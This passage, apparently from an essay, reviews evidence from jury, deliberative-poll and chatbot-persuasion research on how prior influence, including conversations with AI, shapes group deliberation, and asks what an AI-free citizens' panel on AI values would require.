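| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | About +0.2 |
| Restrictive, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | About +1.3 |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | About +0.8 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | About +0.5 |

The researchers concluded that rules of this kind curb polarisation, since restrictive people became more permissive even among themselves. The comparison with the control group, in the last column, weakens this conclusion. The control group, who only filled in surveys, moved about half a point towards the middle from both sides, perhaps because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Compared with this control group, the restrictive like-minded groups barely moved,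 and the permissive ones became noticeably more extreme.

By this measure, all four kinds of participant became more permissive. Some may have felt pressure to sound tolerant in front of a moderator, but the surveys were anonymous, and restrictive people from like-minded groups became even more permissive in the three weeks after the event.

Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund tested deliberative rules more directly in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019). They divided people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and put them in like-minded groups, some with rules and some without. Only the groups without rules polarised. This is the better evidence that procedure can prevent polarisation, because only the procedure differed.

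### Mixed juries make fewer mistakes

An isolated group has to rely on its own members, so it matters who they are. Sommers (2006) showed 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan a 30-minute video of a Black man's trial for sexual assault and gave each jury up to an hour to reach a verdict. Most participants were on real jury duty that week. Fifteen juries had four White and two Black members, and the other fourteen were all White.

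| Average per jury | Mixed | All-White |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |

Black jurors raised race more often, but White jurors accounted for most of the difference in facts between mixed and all-White juries. The difference therefore didn't come mainly from Black jurors contributing what White jurors didn't know. On average, a White juror was the first to mention 5.3 facts in a mixed jury, compared with 4.3 in an all-White one. Before anyone had spoken about the case, 34% of White jurors in mixed juries would have convicted, compared with 51% in all-White ones. Seeing who else was on the jury seems to have changed how White jurors thought about the evidence.

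Sommers could not show that mixed juries reached better verdicts, since only one of the 29 juries convicted and 12 could not agree. In a later study with 433 participants, Bergold and Margaret Kovera gave some mock juries a strong case and others a weak one, to check the verdicts against the evidence. Mixed juries analysed the evidence at a higher level, but both mixed and unmixed juries gave verdicts that fitted the strength of the case. Perhaps the cases were clear enough for even a mediocre discussion to settle them.

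These results add to the worry about who agrees to be isolated. If weeks away from home deter people with young children or insecure jobs, those who remain may be too alike to discuss the question as carefully as a more varied group would.

### What became of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made the best-known argument against closed groups. In 1971 he used the word "groupthink" for what happens when a close-knit group wants agreement so badly that it stops examining its plans. He blamed it for failures such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The causes he listed include insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, a lack of methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds.

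Reviewers disagree about how much of Janis's theory of groupthink survives. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found some support in studies of historical decisions. In one, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions and found that faults of structure and procedure were strongly linked to the urge to agree, but group cohesion, which Janis thought essential, was not. Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases and found that insulation was one of the best predictors of groupthink. But scholars chose many of these cases because they had ended in disaster, and warning signs are easy to find once the outcome is known.

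Experiments support the theory less. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported only two, and seven of the relationships ran significantly in the opposite direction. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, complained that people accept the theory with the same unthinking conformity it warns about. Aldag, a critic of the theory for decades, thinks it remains popular because it makes a good story. His case against the theory as a whole is persuasive, but Park's participants were role-playing a made-up decision, which can't reproduce months in which a president's advisers hear only from one another, so the harm done by insulation remains an open question.

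One case Esser reviews is the jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug charges in 1984. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found most of Janis's conditions for groupthink, including insulation, but none of its symptoms, which they credited mainly to the jurors' methodical procedure. A single case is weak evidence, but this one agrees with the Finnish experiments on rules.

### Briefed but not sealed off

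James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. Organisers recruit a random sample, send everyone balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a few days. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts with competing views. They answer the same questionnaire before and after. Campaigners can't canvass them during the sessions, but participants can still follow the news and talk to their families.

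The first poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in 1994 with about 300 people from across Britain. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. Participants also answered more factual questions correctly afterwards.

A larger poll, America in One Room, brought 523 voters to Dallas in September 2019. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that experts from both parties vetted the briefings on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that supporters of the two parties moved closer together. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%.

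Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked whether the small groups in such polls polarise. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

P = S(A₂ − A₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are a group's average opinion before and after discussion. S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5, and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarised, with a P of 0.1, while one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 has a P of −0.1.

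The researchers applied this to 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme (a positive P) in only 45% of pairs, and P averaged −0.022, a very slight movement away from that extreme. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60% of pairs, though usually only slightly. Groups were also slightly more likely to move away from the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members than towards them.

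Fishkin co-wrote the study, but Sunstein, who has done more than anyone to publicise group polarisation, agrees that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise. He credits the setting, in which participants receive material on each issue (Sunstein, 2000). Luskin and colleagues go further and treat the lack of polarisation as a sign that people were weighing the merits of the arguments. That doesn't follow so easily, because opinions that shifted at random would also move towards the nearer extreme about half the time.

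The main criticism of deliberative polls is that the organisers control almost everything participants learn. They write or approve the briefings, pick the experts and train the moderators. A slant in any of these could move every group in the same direction, and calculating P would not reveal it. People with strong views may also stay away. In the Finnish experiment, among people with restrictive views on immigration who accepted an invitation, those who failed to turn up were significantly more hostile to immigration than those who came.

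Citizens' assemblies use similar methods over a longer period and usually vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the constitutional ban on abortion. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the law, and went home between weekends. 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

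In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system almost unanimously. About 58% of voters supported it the following year, just short of the 60% it needed. Both assemblies show that ordinary people can master a difficult subject while living at home. The Irish result also came close to the public's view, although the two votes were on different questions, and a referendum majority can be wrong too.

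### Does the briefing make the difference?

The contrast between Colorado and Fishkin's polls suggests that giving a group good information matters as much as keeping bad information out. But the polls also had mixed groups and moderators, so the contrast alone can't show that the briefings caused the different results.

In the Finnish immigration experiment, the share of questions that participants answered correctly rose from 43% to 63%, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. They improved on the questions that the briefing had answered, so they seem to have learned the facts from the briefing rather than from each other. Neither what people knew nor what they learned explained how their opinions changed, except that in the permissive like-minded groups, only the people who had learned nothing became more extreme. This fits Sunstein's view that ignorance feeds polarisation,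 but it comes from a small subgroup.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found a larger role for information in a citizens' jury on the future of a road through rainforest in Queensland. Most of the change in the jurors' views came while they visited the site and heard from experts, before their formal discussions began. However, there were only a dozen jurors, and people who hear evidence together usually talk about it informally, so some of the early change may have come from discussion.

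Briefings clearly teach people facts and sometimes change their minds. But there is stronger evidence that rules and moderators prevent polarisation than that briefings do, because Strandberg and colleagues tested rules and moderators separately.

### The wish to go home

Isolation also puts pressure on members to agree, because anyone who holds out keeps the others from going home. Critics of the quick Simpson verdict suspected that this pressure had influenced the jury.

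Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed their first votes. Devine and colleagues report in their review that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. Majorities may have worn minorities down, or, just as plausibly, most jurors may have understood the evidence and persuaded the rest. One experiment in the review found that juries disagreed more and shared more information when they had to be unanimous. These juries also took longer when the majority wanted to convict. A unanimity rule gives the majority a reason to answer the minority, but jurors in the minority then bear the burden of delaying everybody.

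People find it much harder to dissent alone. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the error about a third of the time, but far less often if one other person answered correctly. Sommers put two Black jurors in each mixed jury partly for this reason. A panel on contested values might likewise seat at least two people from any minority whose view it wants to hear.

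Deadlines increase the pressure. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster (1991) had an accomplice disagree with a group either early in its discussion or close to the deadline, and the other members rejected him more strongly when time was short. With a fixed finishing time, members know they will go home on Sunday whatever happens, so nobody has to give in to be released, but anyone who raises a new objection on Sunday afternoon will be unpopular.

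The evidence on fatigue is weaker. A study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that the share of favourable decisions fell from about 65% to almost zero as a session wore on, then recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, which could explain much of the decline. Mock juries offer little evidence on fatigue because the typical experiment in Devine and colleagues' review allowed 30 minutes of deliberation, while a sequestered jury may spend more than a week in a hotel.

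### Quality without an answer key

Bergold could check her juries' verdicts because she knew which case was stronger, but nobody can check a panel's view of what an AI system should value in the same way. Moderation is not a safe sign of quality either. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) dispute the usual assumption that moderating is good and polarising suspect. They found that Finnish participants whose views moderated and those whose views polarised had similar social backgrounds and similar ways of thinking and feeling. Someone who learns that a practice is crueller than she thought may be right to take a more extreme view of it.

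Luskin and colleagues define the quality of a person's attitude as its closeness to the one she would hold after unlimited information and reflection. If A is her present attitude and A\* that ideal one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, quality is 1 − |A − A\*|. They admit that nobody can observe A\*. They also take A\* to be the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests, which works for a question such as whether to build a power station but is circular when the panel is trying to decide what its members should value.

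In practice organisers have to use indirect measures. The simplest is knowledge gained, the rise in the share of factual questions that participants answer correctly. It is cheap and objective, and a panel that believes falsehoods about its subject will clearly struggle to judge it well. But the Finnish results show that it can mainly measure attention to the briefing. The organisers also choose which facts count. And two people who know the same facts can still disagree about whether an AI system should ever deceive someone for her own good.

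Another measure is whether participants understand the reasons on each side. An interviewer could ask each person to state the strongest case against her own view, and her opponents could judge whether she had stated it fairly. This comes closer to what deliberation is for, but it favours articulate people, and a skilled debater can recite an argument without taking it seriously. Participants may also perform for the judges, much as newcomers to the Federal Reserve's committee quoted more numbers once they knew the public would read the transcripts.

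Organisers could also convene several panels independently and see whether they agree. Three Texas electricity companies did something similar in 1996, when each held a deliberative poll of its own customers on how to meet future demand. In all three polls, people moved away from renewable energy as their first choice and towards conservation. This agreement makes it unlikely that one forceful participant or one odd group produced the result.

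But panels can also agree because they share a bias. Any two of the Boulder groups would probably have agreed about civil unions, as would any two from Colorado Springs. Panels that use the same briefing can share its mistakes. A fairer test would have different organisers write the briefings and draw members from the whole population.

Even then, some disagreement would be due to chance. Suppose that a share p of the public would support a proposal after deliberating. If two panels of n people are random samples, the standard deviation of the difference between their levels of support is

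√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 55% and panels of 100, that is about 7 percentage points. Nearly one panel in five would lack a majority for the proposal, even if every panel deliberated perfectly. Real panels would probably vary more, because their members influence one another.

The last measure is whether participants still endorse the result months later, which is a more demanding test than whether they enjoyed the process on the final day. Grönlund (2021) found that participants tend to be satisfied however much their group disagreed, so satisfaction is weak evidence of quality. A later survey can show that the mood of the room swayed people. Participants in America in One Room eventually returned to their old views but became more likely to take part in civic life, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022).

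It isn't clear whether their views in Dallas or their later ones deserve more weight. They may have reconsidered calmly at home, or gone back to the same friends and news channels that had shaped their opinions before Dallas. Someone who still endorses the result may have judged well or may just dislike admitting a mistake. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people why they had changed their minds and whom they had talked to since, including chatbots.

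## What does isolation at the end leave untouched?

Before a group is isolated, its members have already acquired most of what they will use to decide. A juror, cardinal or panel member arrives with beliefs about how the world works, words for describing it and a sense of which options are realistic, and uses these to judge everything said in the room.

The main objection to isolating people shortly before a decision is that it stops only new influence. Their judgments still rest on beliefs, concepts and options they acquired earlier. That earlier influence shrinks only as far as it fades, or someone corrects it, before the decision.

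The first two steps are hard to dispute. How much the conclusion matters depends on how fast influence fades and how easily people can correct it. Researchers have studied both questions in mock jurors who had read about a case and in people who had talked to a chatbot.

### What jurors bring from the news

Pretrial publicity is news coverage of a case before its trial. In a typical experiment on its effects, some mock jurors read damaging stories about a defendant, others read something unrelated, and all then see the same trial. In 1999 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 such tests, with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative coverage were more likely to find the defendant guilty, according to a summary of the research in The Jury Expert (2014). The average correlation was a modest 0.16. If half of all mock jurors voted guilty, that correlation would mean guilty votes from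 about 58% of those who had seen the coverage and 42% of the rest.

*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a Purdue University thesis that pooled 98 results, also found that coverage favourable to the defendant makes people see less guilt. In a 2022 meta-analysis of mock jurors and mock juries, Lori Hoetger and colleagues again found that publicity shifts verdicts.

Jon Bruschke, who studies communication at California State University, Fullerton, thinks such experiments exaggerate the effects of pretrial publicity. According to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he argues that real jurors have longer to forget, because trials often start six months to two years after the arraignment, while experimenters wait only weeks. In one test he cites, people read three front-page stories that named a murderer 17 times, and two weeks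 later only one person could recall the name. Bruschke also examined every federal murder trial over three years and found equal conviction rates in cases with heavy publicity and those with none.

He is right about the delays, but a juror can forget a man's name and still have a bad impression of him. In Steblay's analysis, pretrial coverage had a larger effect in studies with a longer gap between the coverage and the judgment, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. Conviction rates are also hard to compare, because the cases that attract reporters may have stronger evidence or better lawyers. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* describes a more realistic test, which used a real trial and included 115 people who had been exposed to the actual local coverage. They tended to favor the side their coverage favored, and the evidence at the trial did not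 remove this effect.

Judges usually tell jurors to disregard what they have read. Kerr (1994) noted in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* that many judges, lawyers and jurors deny that publicity prejudices trials, largely because of personal experience, but systematic research shows that it can. In 1990 Geoffrey Kramer, Kerr and John Carroll gave 791 mock jurors either factual publicity, such as a criminal record, or emotional publicity meant to turn them against the defendant. The judge's instructions did not reduce the effect of either kind. A delay of several days removed the effect of the factual publicity but not the emotional publicity.

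Discussion strengthened the jurors' bias. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarises a 2020 experiment by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy, who tested the courts' common assumption that deliberation corrects for publicity. They formed 96 mock juries to try a babysitter accused of murdering a baby. According to the University of South Florida, juries whose members had all read stories against the prosecution acquitted every time, while juries whose members had all read stories against the defendant convicted 38% of the time. In mixed juries, members who had read the stories passed some of their bias on to members who hadn't.

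### From twelve leanings to one verdict

The majority on the first ballot usually wins, as Kalven and Zeisel found in their 225 trials, so a small lean in each juror can become a larger one in the verdict. Suppose that each of 12 people leans towards conviction with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least seven lean that way is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

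where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 12. With p at 50%, the chance is about 39%. A majority for acquittal is equally likely, and the other 23% are ties. If prior exposure raises p to 58%, the chance of a majority for conviction rises to about 61%, and the chance of a majority for acquittal falls to about 20%.

Suppose that the first-ballot majority wins 90% of the time, ties break evenly and no jury hangs. The chance of a conviction then rises from 50% to about 67%. An 8-point shift in each member produces a 17-point shift in the outcome, even though nobody has approached the group since its isolation began.

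Real juries are less symmetrical than the calculation assumes. Devine and colleagues list an experiment in which two-thirds majorities prevailed much more often when they favored acquittal than when they favored conviction, so publicity against a defendant may change fewer verdicts than the calculation implies. A citizens' panel has no presumption of innocence to slow a majority.

A larger panel makes a shared lean more decisive, because adding members evens out individual quirks but not an influence that has reached all of them. With 100 members, the same rise from 50% to 58% increases the chance of a majority from 46% to about 94%.

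### How long a conversation with a chatbot lasts

In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that after a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed fell by about 20% on average, and that the effect was undiminished two months later. Political opinions seem to drift back faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them, in chats averaging nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

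The figure of about 40% after a month is therefore a fair summary, although it comes from one model that is now old. If the effect decays exponentially, losing the same proportion every day, the share left after t days is

0.4^(t/30)

Two days of isolation would leave about 94% of the effect, and it would take about 98 days to fall below 5%.

A longer follow-up suggests that AI's persuasive effect does not decay exponentially. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In September 2026 they re-surveyed 2,782 people five to ten months (median ten) after their conversations. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. Human persuaders had initially moved people by 7.3 points, but the researchers could no longer detect any effect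 at the follow-up.

| Time since the conversation | Share left if 40% remains after a month | Share left if 14% remains after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 94% | 99% |
| 2 weeks | 65% | 91% |
| 1 month | 40% | 82% |
| 98 days | 5% | 53% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% |

Neither exponential curve fits both measurements. The most likely explanation is that influence fades quickly at first and then very slowly, though the two studies also used different models, issues and participants. A fast early drop would make a weekend of isolation more useful than the table implies, since people might lose much of the effect in the first few days, but nobody seems to have measured it that early. The slow later decline means that waiting three months would probably not remove the rest.

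How long an effect lasts also varies with what the conversation changed. In the 2026 research, AI persuaded people to give more to Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that AI dialogues made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the gain was just as large after 14 days.

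In the experiment closest to value deliberation, a small study titled *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to change the rating and four with a neutral chatbot. On a nine-point scale, low ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later.

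These results need replicating before anyone relies on them. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way without any persuasion, as the Finnish control group's answers on immigration did. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but their comparison ratings started close to the middle, where there was little room to drift. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that the persuasion went unnoticed, but this is indirect evidence at best.

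### Why repeated exposure is harder to undo

All these experiments measured one or a few conversations, whereas about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. Suppose that somebody has a conversation every week that pushes her in the same direction, and that each push fades to 40% after a month. About 81% of a push survives a week, so the pushes pile up:

1 + 0.81 + 0.65 + 0.53 + …

The total levels off at about 5.2 times the effect of one conversation. After a month without chatbots, the remaining effect on her would still be about 2.1 times the effect on someone who had a single conversation that morning.

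This sum is probably too high, because the tenth conversation on a theme is unlikely to shift anyone's opinion as much as the first, and most ordinary conversations aren't attempts to persuade. But it also leaves out what she does with the opinion in the meantime. She may defend it to a friend, choose reading that supports it or forget where it came from, and then it no longer depends on the chatbot.

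### Influences that do not fade

Fading applies to opinions on questions that somebody has already asked. Influence over which questions get asked is different, because a group may never discover what it failed to consider. The cardinals, for example, form their ideas of who is a serious candidate during the open meetings before the conclave. If a panel on AI values inherits a list of six topics, taking away its members' phones for two days will not lead them to add a seventh.

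Even the order of items on an agenda can affect decisions. Microeconomic Insights' *Jury verdicts* describes a study by Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson of over 900 juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1751 and 1808. Each jury tried dozens of cases in a row. A guilty verdict raised the chance of another in the next case by 6.7% to 14.1%, and the effect was strongest when the two cases were similar. The jurors seem to have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier verdicts.

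Vocabulary can also stay with people longer than any particular argument. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans, including when describing their own culture. *Reactive Writers* (2026) calls writing assistants "algorithmic agenda-setting technologies" because they influence what people think and write about as well as how they write. Someone who has learned to discuss AI in terms of "helpfulness" and "harm" may find it harder to raise a concern about dignity or idleness that fits neither word.

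Writing assistants can also change people's opinions, even when they haven't asked the AI for its view. In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote about the value of social media. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* extends this finding in two experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved towards the position built into the autocomplete suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

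Finally, isolation can't change who is in the room. If the organisers chose the members badly, the closed doors only preserve the result.

### When the influence goes round in a circle

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies what happens when models learn from people who have already learned from models. In its formal model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy observations, tells the AI what she believes and receives its summary of everybody's beliefs. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice.

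Two numbers determine whether this does lasting damage. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. Confidence that travels from the users to the AI and back is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and fresh evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than the evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust a summary of a huge crowd less than one of a small group. Their model also assumes that users never talk to one another, and it leaves out AI capabilities that don't come from human opinion.

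The researchers looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the service switched to a newer version. Over the whole period, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six versions of the test pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

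They call this early evidence and admit that they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have found new uses for each new version. There is firmer laboratory evidence that bias can pass from an AI back to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, but judging faces is very different from deciding what matters.

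If lock-in did occur, isolating a panel at the end would do little about it. The members would already agree by the time they put their phones away. Running several panels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would all come from the same narrowed population.

### What late isolation still does

Isolation at the end is still useful. Once a panel's members are known, a company or government with an interest in the outcome has perhaps a hundred people to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that AI could do this better than canvassers paid £140 an hour. Nobody can target the members before they are selected, so isolation that starts when they learn of their selection would prevent such targeting almost completely.

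Recent influence is also the strongest. If 40% of an effect survives a month, a conversation on the eve of the decision has two and a half times as much effect on it as the same conversation a month earlier. Late influence may have the most effect on people who haven't made up their minds, such as late-deciding voters.

Another reply is that deliberation can expose what people absorbed earlier. One member repeats a figure she got from a chatbot, another knows it is wrong, and the group drops it. This surely happens, but the mock juries show that talk alone doesn't reliably correct such errors, since jurors who had read the same stories reinforced one another. It works better when members arrive with different influences and can get reliable facts, as in deliberative polls. If most of a panel have used the same two or three chatbots, there may be no one on it who would notice the error.

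### Trying to undo prior exposure

Starting the isolation earlier would let more of the effect fade, but it soon becomes impractical. If 40% of a conversation's effect survives a month, about 29% would remain even after 40 days, which is how long South Korea confines its exam writers. Organisers could instead ask members to live at home and avoid chatbots for three months. That would be cheap, but organisers could check compliance no better than courts can with jurors. The 1990 experiment also suggests that waiting helps people discard facts more than feelings, and views about values may involve a lot of feeling.

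Courts rely more on screening jurors, or they move the trial to a place the coverage hasn't reached. Kistler (2024) examines when American judges must ask jurors exactly what they have seen. In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't generally require this, although eight of the twelve jurors in that case had heard something about it. Judges may ask only whether jurors can be impartial, but Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) concludes from Ruva and Coy's experiment that asking people whether they can set publicity aside has limited value. Both remedies would help a panel on AI less than they help a court, because so many people use chatbots and people everywhere have heard of them.

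With disclosure, these people stay on the panel but report what they have used and for what purpose. This probably wouldn't free them from the influence. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) reports a similar failure with an educational video about implicit bias, which mock jurors watched about nine days after reading pretrial publicity. Disclosure is more useful to the organisers, who could check whether heavy users of one chatbot vote differently from everyone else. A difference wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused it, since heavy users may also be younger or richer, but it would help the organisers decide what to investigate.

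The most promising remedy is counter-briefing, which means giving people the case against what they have already heard. *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity Reduces or Eliminates Mock-Juror Bias* (Ruva, Dickman and Mayes) reports an experiment with eight news stories spread over 10 to 12 days. Some mock jurors read only stories that leaned one way, and others read a mixture, which reduced or removed the bias. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for instructions or warnings, but the mock jurors got both sides within two weeks, while a panel member may have heard one side for years.

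Counter-briefing requires organisers to know which view the earlier influence favoured. That is easy when a newspaper has called a man a murderer, but much harder after thousands of private conversations, in which different models may have favoured different views on different days. Organisers would also have many claims to answer. In the 2026 research, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Organisers could put the panel's questions to the most popular chatbots in advance and ask people to write replies to the usual answers. But the briefing would then draw on AI, which AI-free deliberation rules out.

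## What would it take to deliberate about values without AI?

Several writers on AI want to protect human deliberation, but none of them proposes that people deliberate without AI. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want, learn from each other and settle disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition and push people towards whatever views help them win. People could pause competition while they deliberate, but that would mean halting wars and even some economic growth. He prefers to decouple the two by having AI systems compete on people's behalf and keep them safe. People could then take as long as they liked to decide what to do with the results.

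This plan needs AI that already does what its owners want. It protects people from pressure rather than from AI, and it lets them hand over some of their thinking once they trust an AI's judgment more than their own. Christiano admits it doesn't solve the problem of persuasion, because people can't learn from each other without also being able to manipulate each other. Groups could deliberate separately for a long time, but they might struggle to trust each other when they met again.

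He also worries that competition helps expose bad thinking, so a community protected from it could reach absurd conclusions and never find out. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, pressed him on whether most groups would go wrong this way. Christiano replied that he saw little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding.

Christiano had earlier imagined a much stricter kind of isolation. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to define a goal for an AI without listing any values. Roughly, the AI would work out what a particular person would conclude after reflecting in a sealed, imaginary environment with enormous computing power, and then act on that conclusion. The imaginary person could use any software she liked, including AI, and would bring everything she had absorbed beforehand. Christiano considered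 this the first precise goal he knew of that wasn't obviously terrible, but not an adequate way to control AI.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection". Once humanity is safe from extinction and similar disasters, it would spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Ord does not ask anyone to give up AI. Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) warns that a well-meaning AI could put people in situations that their values were never suited to, and that a hostile one could corrupt their values on purpose, but it proposes no institution to prevent either.

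Nobody appears to have run an assembly on the values of an AI system that banned the use of AI, or to have published a full design for one. Citizens have discussed AI more broadly, as in a Swiss assembly in November 2025 on what role AI should play in society. Its members worried that the technology was developing too fast for politics, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Anyone designing an AI-free assembly therefore has to borrow from other settings, beginning with evidence on whether people stop using AI when asked.

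### Asking people not to use AI

The earliest evidence comes from people who do small tasks online for pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on the site Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a research abstract. In a follow-up on Prolific, a similar site that caters to researchers, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tried to reduce such use. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, which differed in what the instructions said and in how hard it was to copy the text into a chatbot. Software trained to tell human summaries from machine-written ones then estimated how many people had used a model:

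| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request worked best when combined with an obstacle, but about one person in six still seems to have ignored it. These figures are rough because the software makes mistakes. The researchers also looked for near-certain signs of model use, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page. They caught 31 people this way, only 11 of whom admitted using a model. People who often used ChatGPT in daily life, a habit that is now much more common, were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task.

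More recent results depend heavily on who takes part. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. On Mechanical Turk, they flagged 41 of 49 people. On Prolific, they flagged 4 of 50 people who had received no instruction about AI, and none of another 50 they had asked to avoid it.

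That suggests a polite request may be enough for people who are already fairly conscientious. But the difference between four people and none could easily be chance, and none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Xu and Malkin also had no way to confirm who had used AI. Their method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer, which they thought unlikely because retyping saves no time. This is reasonable for a survey that pays $1.25, but members of a values panel would have less reason to hurry.

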